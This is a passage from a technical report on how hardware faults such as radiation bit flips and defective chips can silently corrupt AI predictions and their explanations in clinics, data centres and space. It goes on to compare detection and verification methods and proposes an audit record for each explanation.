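At sea level in New York, the usual reference point, about 13 such neutrons cross each square centimetre per hour. The rate is then about 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one event in 170 years. The paper uses a flux 500 times higher for an altitude of 40,000 feet. The same calculation for the other outcomes gives these average times between events:

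| Outcome | One chip at sea level | 1,000 chips at sea level | One chip at 40,000 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers, right class | 170 years | 2 months | 4 months |
| Wrong class | 10,600 years | 11 years | 21 years |
| Crash | 5,500 years | 5.5 years | 11 years |

The conversion assumes that errors increase in proportion to the number of neutrons and that the chip is always computing. The experimenters had also switched off the function that repairs the chip's configuration memory, because otherwise it would have fixed almost every flipped bit before the next picture. A device with this function on should do better. But protection can also raise the share of silent corruptions that change the result, as Gnad and colleagues found with error correction on GPUs. Rech (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Automotive and Aerospace Applications*, reports the same for a GPU that detects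 objects in pictures.

An event rate doesn't measure how long each event lasts. At ChipIr, the experimenters reset the chip after every error, but in a clinic a flipped configuration bit would stay until someone restarted the device. Suppose the clinic processes 100,000 photographs a year and restarts the device once a month. If a bit flipped halfway through the month, the altered circuit would produce about 4,000 predictions and their explanations before the next restart.

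*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that persisted from one prediction to the next. Memon and colleagues ran a small image network in a proton beam on ten pictures, none of which showed a bird. In one block of 100 predictions, the first 61 were correct and the other 39 were all "bird". Results kept arriving at the normal pace, one every 23 to 24 milliseconds, and monitoring of the software, memory and power showed no problem during the block. The experiment reloaded the accelerator after every 100 predictions, but the next block never finished, so Memon and colleagues can't tell whether the reload cleared the underlying problem.

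If LIME had been running at the time and the scores had been as constant as the class, it would have assigned no importance to any part of the picture. Memon and colleagues recorded only the predicted class, so nobody can check this. Their records also can't show corruption that left the class unchanged, which was the most common kind in the ChipIr test.

The researchers count the 39 wrong answers as one event. They recorded two such events in the whole campaign, far too few for a precise rate, and warn that their results apply only to this system. Applying the results to a satellite would also require knowing the mix of particles and energies in its orbit, since the figure of 13 neutrons per hour is for ground level.

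### From faulty machines to faulty explanations

These figures can't be converted directly into a rate of wrong explanations. Zheng and colleagues replayed the computations that had first exposed each defective GPU, and the share of wrong results ranged from one in 100 million to 100%. The clinic's explainer makes 100 million model runs a year, 1,000 for each of 100,000 photographs. If its runs failed as often as these replays did, a defective GPU could spoil anything from one run a year to all of them.

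The real range for a clinic could be different. The replays used the same computations that had triggered the fault, but a small image network might never produce the numbers that trigger it, or might produce them for every photograph. The operators' counts come mostly from training, which puts a heavy load on the chips. A wrong number inside the network may also disappear before it reaches the heatmap.

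### Why a wrong explanation would be hard to notice

The cases above involve missing data, failed training runs and misclassifications, but none involves an explanation. This is weak evidence that faults do not affect explanations, because a wrong explanation would be reported only if someone noticed the error.

In each of these cases, the investigators could check the result against a reference. Certain rows should have been in the database, and Memon and colleagues knew what the ten pictures showed. The specialist usually has no such reference for a heatmap.

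Repeating the explanation doesn't reliably show whether the hardware is faulty. After a transient fault, the second heatmap will be normal, and with LIME or Kernel SHAP the specialist would probably attribute the difference to random sampling. Even a permanent defect can seem to disappear. Zheng and colleagues describe a training job that engineers restarted ten times from the same saved state. The loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, jumped in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and jumped in several later ones, each time at a different point. An engineer who had stopped after the fourth run could have concluded that the problem was gone.

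People also suspect the software first. At ByteDance, engineers often spent days or weeks looking for a bug before anyone considered the hardware. A clinic with one strange heatmap has much less reason to investigate, and if it did send the chip back, the maker might find nothing wrong.

### Where the risk is probably greatest

No one has measured which users get the most faulty explanations, so what follows is inference from the fault rates and how explainers work.

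Permanent defects are probably the main danger in data centres. Error correction there fixes most of the bit flips that radiation causes in memory, but a defective arithmetic unit can keep corrupting explanations until someone finds it. Meta warns that corruption in a model that serves the public can affect thousands of users. A defect that only maintenance tests can catch could corrupt explanations for up to 60 days before the chip's next test.

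Hardware faults may be a bigger problem in small devices outside data centres. *The Fault in Our Chips* (Kundu, Das and colleagues, 2025) lists physical exposure and limited on-chip resources among the problems of such devices. The board that Memon and colleagues tested has no error correction in its main memory. A clinic also has no fleet to compare its device with and probably does not test it regularly. Google found 88% of the defective machines of one type after deployment. Without that kind of monitoring, a similar defect could stay in a clinic's device for the rest of its life.

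Radiation may also matter more for such devices than Meta's comparison of one per thousand with one per million suggests. If the clinic used the ChipIr chip without any repair function, it would have about a 6% chance over ten years of at least one event with wrong numbers but the right class. If Google's rate applied, its chance of owning a defective chip would be about 0.1%. A defect would probably do more damage, however, because restarting the device wouldn't remove it.

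Aircraft and spacecraft receive far more radiation than hardware on the ground. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, cite proton tests showing that two commercial AI chips, Intel's Myriad X and Google's Edge TPU, suit only short missions in low Earth orbit. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) adds that radiation could become a bigger problem for AI if companies build the data centres they have proposed for space. Explanation methods that need thousands of model runs would be the most exposed to brief faults in space.

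## Ways to check that an explanation matches the computation

A specialist who can't tell a damaged heatmap from a sound one has to rely on checks of the machine that computed it. The table compares five common checks and treats a flipped bit in a stored weight as permanent. Nobody appears to have tested these checks on explanations, so the entries are inferred from what each check compares.

| Check | Transient fault in the prediction | Transient fault in the explainer | Permanent fault | Extra cost |
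|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Single flips in memory | Single flips in memory | Single stuck bits in memory | 12.5% more memory |
| Weight checksum | No | No | Wrong stored weights only | One pass through the weights |
| Second run on the same device | Yes | Yes | No | Twice the computing |
| Run on a second device | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless both devices have it | Twice the computing and another device |
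| Three devices and a majority vote | Yes, and corrects it | Yes, and corrects it | Yes, unless two devices have it | 200% more hardware |

### Error-correcting memory and checksums

The usual error-correcting code stores eight check bits with every 64 bits of data, which takes 12.5% more memory, according to *BARE-AI*. It would correct the error from the clinic's worn cell every time the processor read the weight. However, *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for detecting flipped bits in language models, cites a field study of main memory in which this kind of code was inadequate for a substantial share of the faults. The code also doesn't protect the arithmetic units.

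*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes bit flips in stored weights from bit flips in temporary values, such as a layer's outputs, which the next input overwrites. Error-correcting memory can detect both. A weight checksum is a short number that software computes from all the weights and compares with the number for the validated model, so it can detect only flips in the stored weights.

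A checksum that only adds up the weights can miss errors. If two bit flips swap the weights 40 and 8 in the two-feature model, the sum is still 48. A cryptographic hash would almost certainly change, because it depends on the value and position of every bit. Hashing a 100-megabyte network at one gigabyte per second takes about a tenth of a second.

The software has to hash the weights in GPU memory, because an intact file on disk doesn't prove that those weights are intact. If it hashes them before the prediction and after the explainer has finished, it also catches a weight that changed in between.

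### Running the computation again

LIME and Kernel SHAP normally run the model on the unaltered input. Comparing that output with the recorded prediction takes almost no extra computation and catches a transient fault that disturbed only the prediction. Catching a fault in the explainer requires repeating the explanation with the same random seed, because otherwise variation from random sampling will hide the fault. Some GPU software also adds numbers in a varying order, which changes the last digits, so the comparison needs a deterministic setting or a small tolerance.

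For exact Shapley values, repeating a few runs is enough to catch most of the faults that matter. With 20 features, only the 42 runs that include no features, one feature, 19 features or all 20 can shift a score by as much as a twentieth of the error in the run's output. An error in any of the other 1,048,534 runs shifts a score by at most 1/380 of the error, which is harmless unless a flipped exponent bit has made the error enormous.

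Running the computation again on a different device can reveal a permanent fault that a rerun on the same device would miss because the wrong result would be the same both times. Since this repeats the exact computation being checked, it can catch the defect even if other inputs rarely trigger it. Both devices must use the same number format, since quantization alone can change a heatmap considerably.

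The clinic could limit the extra computation by sending only one photograph in 100 to a second device. If a permanent defect distorts a tenth of the heatmaps, this check would reveal it after ten comparisons on average, which is about 1,000 photographs or four days. The same sampling is nearly useless against transient faults, because it would check only one of the 100 explanations that such faults hit each year in the earlier illustration.

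When two devices disagree, the clinic doesn't know which one is wrong. A third device allows a majority vote. Triple redundancy within a single device protects less. Storing three copies of each weight in one memory guards only against errors in the stored weights, and running the computation three times in a row on one device guards only against transient faults.

### Comparing the scores with the prediction

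Methods that satisfy completeness allow a further check that requires only an addition. Suppose the software records the two-feature model's score of 48 and computes Integrated Gradients a minute later, with a baseline of (0, 0). In between, the bit worth 64 in $w_2$ flips. The attribution is now (40, 72), and

$$40 + 72 = 112 \neq 48$$

The mismatch shows that something went wrong. If the bit had flipped before the prediction, the recorded score would also be 112 and the check would pass, because completeness holds for the faulty model too.

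A mismatch doesn't show which number is wrong, since a transient fault that raised only the prediction to 112 would also leave a gap of 64. Hashing the weights distinguishes this fault from a changed weight, because the transient fault leaves the weights intact.

If the check allows the sum of the scores to differ from the output by 5%, to account for approximation, a flip of the bit worth 2 in $w_2$ would make the sum 50 and pass. A flip of the bit worth 4 would make it 52 and fail. Errors that cancel in the sum, such as those from an intermediate Shapley run, always pass. The check doesn't apply to Grad-CAM or LIME, whose scores needn't add up to the output.

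### LM-Fix and "safe" bit flips

Tahmasivand and colleagues check a language model by giving it a fixed test text and comparing the numbers in its last layer with stored ones, treating any difference as a fault. They tested the check by injecting 500,000 single-bit flips into each of ten models. With a test text of 200 tokens (words or parts of words), it detected between 91.1% and 99.8% of the flips, depending on the model, and added 1.0% to 7.7% to the running time. With a single token, it detected only 8% to 48%.

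They call the undetected flips "silent safe bit-flips", for two reasons. Most of these flips are in the lowest bits of the weights, and they don't noticeably change the model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i)\right)$$

Here $P(x_i)$ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. The formula uses only the model's outputs, and Tahmasivand and colleagues computed no explanations. Their evidence therefore shows that the flips are safe for text quality, but not that they are safe for attributions, which can change while the outputs stay almost the same.

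In the small network with a ReLU, for example, flipping the bit worth 2 in a weight of 100 raised the score only from 48 to 49 but changed the attribution from (40, 8) to (142, −93). Such a jump is less likely in the ten language models because they use smooth functions instead of ReLUs. Most of the undetected flips are probably harmless to explanations too, but checking this would require computing the attributions.

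The check also misses some faults because it runs after the model has written its response and before the user sees it. A wrong weight will still be there at that point, but a transient fault that disturbed only the response will be gone. For the same reason, running the check after an explainer has finished would not catch a transient fault that disturbed only one of the explainer's runs.

After LM-Fix finds a wrong weight, it can recalculate the exact original value from stored data, for up to 50 weights per layer. This takes 1.9% to 5% more memory. An explanation computed after the repair describes the intended model again.

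### Monitoring activations

*BARE-AI* monitors each layer's activations, so it could detect a fault that leaves the predicted class unchanged. The paper reports detection accuracies of up to 98% for image networks and 74% to 95% for language models. Its "explainability" index locates the damaged layer but doesn't show which parts of the input influenced the prediction.

Detection accuracy depends strongly on which bit flips. For 32-bit weights, it was 95% to 98% for exponent bits, 90% to 93% for the sign bit and only 70% to 75% for fraction bits. Guessing would be right half the time if half the tests contained a flip. Because 23 of the 32 bits are fraction bits, average accuracy would be at most about 81% if random flips hit all bits equally often. The paper reports 91.3% for single random flips, so the two tests probably used different mixes of bits.

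False alarms would be a serious problem for explainers. The false-alarm rate was 4.2% in the test with single flips. If that rate applied to each model run, an explanation that takes 1,000 runs would set off about 42 alarms on healthy hardware. The number could be higher, because LIME's altered copies have missing patches and may produce unusual activations even without a fault. The paper leaves the effect of harmless input changes to future work.

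The detector adds under 3% to energy use, under 4% to chip area and about 10% to the time per run. These figures come from a circuit design for a very small detector, whereas the accuracies come from a larger one that ran in software on a GPU. A chip with the small detector might therefore perform worse.

BARE-AI also repairs the model differently from LM-Fix. In the damaged layers, it replaces any weight that looks abnormal with the layer's average weight. This raised the accuracy of an image network from 0.1% to 67.4%, close to the original 69.8%. But heatmaps made from the repaired network describe that network, which differs from both the intended model and the faulty one.

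### Reference heatmaps as a test

The clinic could also use explanations to test its device. An engineer would compute heatmaps for a few known photographs on checked hardware, store them, and have the device recompute them every morning with the same seed. Two searches of preprints in October 2026 found no study that used attributions to detect hardware faults in this way.

Hashing the stored weights detects errors in them more reliably than comparing against a reference heatmap, and takes less computation. The heatmap is more useful for finding defects in the arithmetic units. It can reveal a defect that affects only the explainer's backward pass, which a test of the device's predictions would miss.

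The test requires a map that responds to damage. Guided Backpropagation gives nearly the same map when whole layers are random, so its maps would make poor references. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) illustrates a different problem. For one image of a silicon wafer with a defect in the centre, the Grad-CAM map was almost uniformly dark, while a map made by covering parts of the image and measuring how the output changed highlighted the centre.

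If the reference is a blank Grad-CAM map, a faulty device can pass the test by producing another blank one. The engineer would do better to store the signed values from before Grad-CAM's final ReLU. Comparing them number by number, as LM-Fix does with its last layer, would also reveal changes that would go unnoticed in a similarity score or a visual check.

Even a sensitive map can't reveal a defect that the test photographs don't trigger. Lei and colleagues saw one error in 50 runs on a faulty GPU. At that rate, the clinic's morning test would take 50 days on average to find the defect.

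### Using attributions to choose what to protect

In 2021, *Fault-Tolerant Low-Precision DNNs using Explainable AI* proposed using explanation methods to find the important bits of the weights and protect them with error-correcting codes. For transient faults, it found important activations and protected them with triple redundancy.

*Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* later triplicated the 1% of weights with the highest LRP scores. Under bit flips, the accuracy of a small image network, AlexNet, fell by at most 2%. When the researchers triplicated the largest 1% of weights instead, accuracy fell below 30%. They also compared the memory each method needed to limit the accuracy loss to 5%.

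| Weights triplicated | Extra memory, AlexNet | Extra memory, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 200% | 200% |
| Chosen by size | 21% | 16% |
| Chosen by LRP score | 1% | 1% |

Triplicating 1% of the weights should add 2% to the memory, because each of those weights needs two more copies. The last row is therefore right only if triplicating fewer weights was enough.

The test may favour LRP. The published algorithm injects the flips into the weights LRP selected, although the text describes random injection for the memory comparison. If the accuracy comparison followed the algorithm, the faults hit exactly the weights the LRP version protects.

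The algorithm also always flips the second-highest exponent bit. That bit is 1 in any weight between about 10⁻¹⁹ and 2 in size, and flipping it makes the weight practically zero. LRP scores measure how much a weight contributes, so they should predict the damage from losing it, but they may be worse at predicting the damage from a flip that makes a weight enormous. The researchers measured accuracy and loss but not explanations, so it isn't known whether the protected weights are also the ones that keep heatmaps stable.

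If the model is already faulty when the explainer computes the importance scores, the engineer may protect the wrong weight. Suppose the two-feature model has $w_2 = 72$ instead of 8. The attribution is (40, 72), so the engineer stores three copies of $w_2$ and leaves $w_1$ unprotected, although $w_1$ matters more in the correct model. All three copies hold 72, so the majority vote keeps returning the wrong value. The engineer can avoid this by checking the weight hash before computing the scores, and by also computing them on a second device.

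### Proving that an explanation is correct

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a stricter check for a different threat. A bank that refuses a loan might hide discrimination by giving the customer an explanation of a different model. The system makes the bank commit to its model's weights in advance by publishing a code that fits only those weights. The bank sends a cryptographic proof with each LIME explanation, showing that it ran LIME correctly on the committed weights. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

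The random samples are part of the proof. The bank and the customer each contribute a random number, and the two numbers together determine LIME's altered copies, so the bank can't pick copies that suit it.

Yadav and colleagues designed the proof to catch dishonest model owners, but it should also fail if a hardware fault changes a weight after the commitment or corrupts one of LIME's runs. If a weight was already wrong when the bank committed to it, the proof would still succeed.

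Creating a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes, and checking it took up to 0.12 seconds. These times are for 300 altered copies and networks with two layers of 16 neurons, which are far smaller than a network that grades photographs. The method also rounds the weights to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy by about 1%, and the proof applies to the rounded model.

The system checks LIME's linear fit without repeating it. It calculates a limit on how far the reported solution can be from the best one and checks that this limit is small. A clinic could use the same calculation, without any cryptography, to catch a fault that occurs after the last model run.

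### A record that others can check

*Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) recommends health checks for devices, feature attributions, signed models and tamper-evident logs for AI in sensors and vehicles, but lists them as separate measures. An engineer checking a particular heatmap needs the information in one place. The record below is an untested proposal based on the preceding analysis, not an existing standard.

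| Entry | What to store | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Weight hash | Hash of the weights in the device's memory, before the prediction and after the explanation | Confirming that the validated weights were in use |
| Device | Serial number of the chip and version of the software | Finding every explanation from a chip that turns out to be defective |
| Precision | Number format of the weights and the arithmetic | Choosing a comparable second device |
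| Random seed | Seed and explainer settings, such as the baseline and number of copies | Repeating the explanation without re-run noise |
| Recorded output | Raw scores for the input and the baseline, and the class explained | Checking completeness and comparing with a fresh run |
| Fault-check status | Which checks ran, when, and with what result, or "none" | Judging which faults the checks could have caught |

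An engineer can use this record and the original photograph to repeat the explanation on a second device. If the stored hashes are correct but the two heatmaps differ, the likely cause is a fault in the arithmetic or in temporary values on one of the devices. If a stored hash is wrong, the clinic shouldn't present the heatmap as an explanation of the model that passed its tests. If the maker later finds a defect in the chip, the clinic can look up which explanations the chip produced after its last successful check and recompute them.
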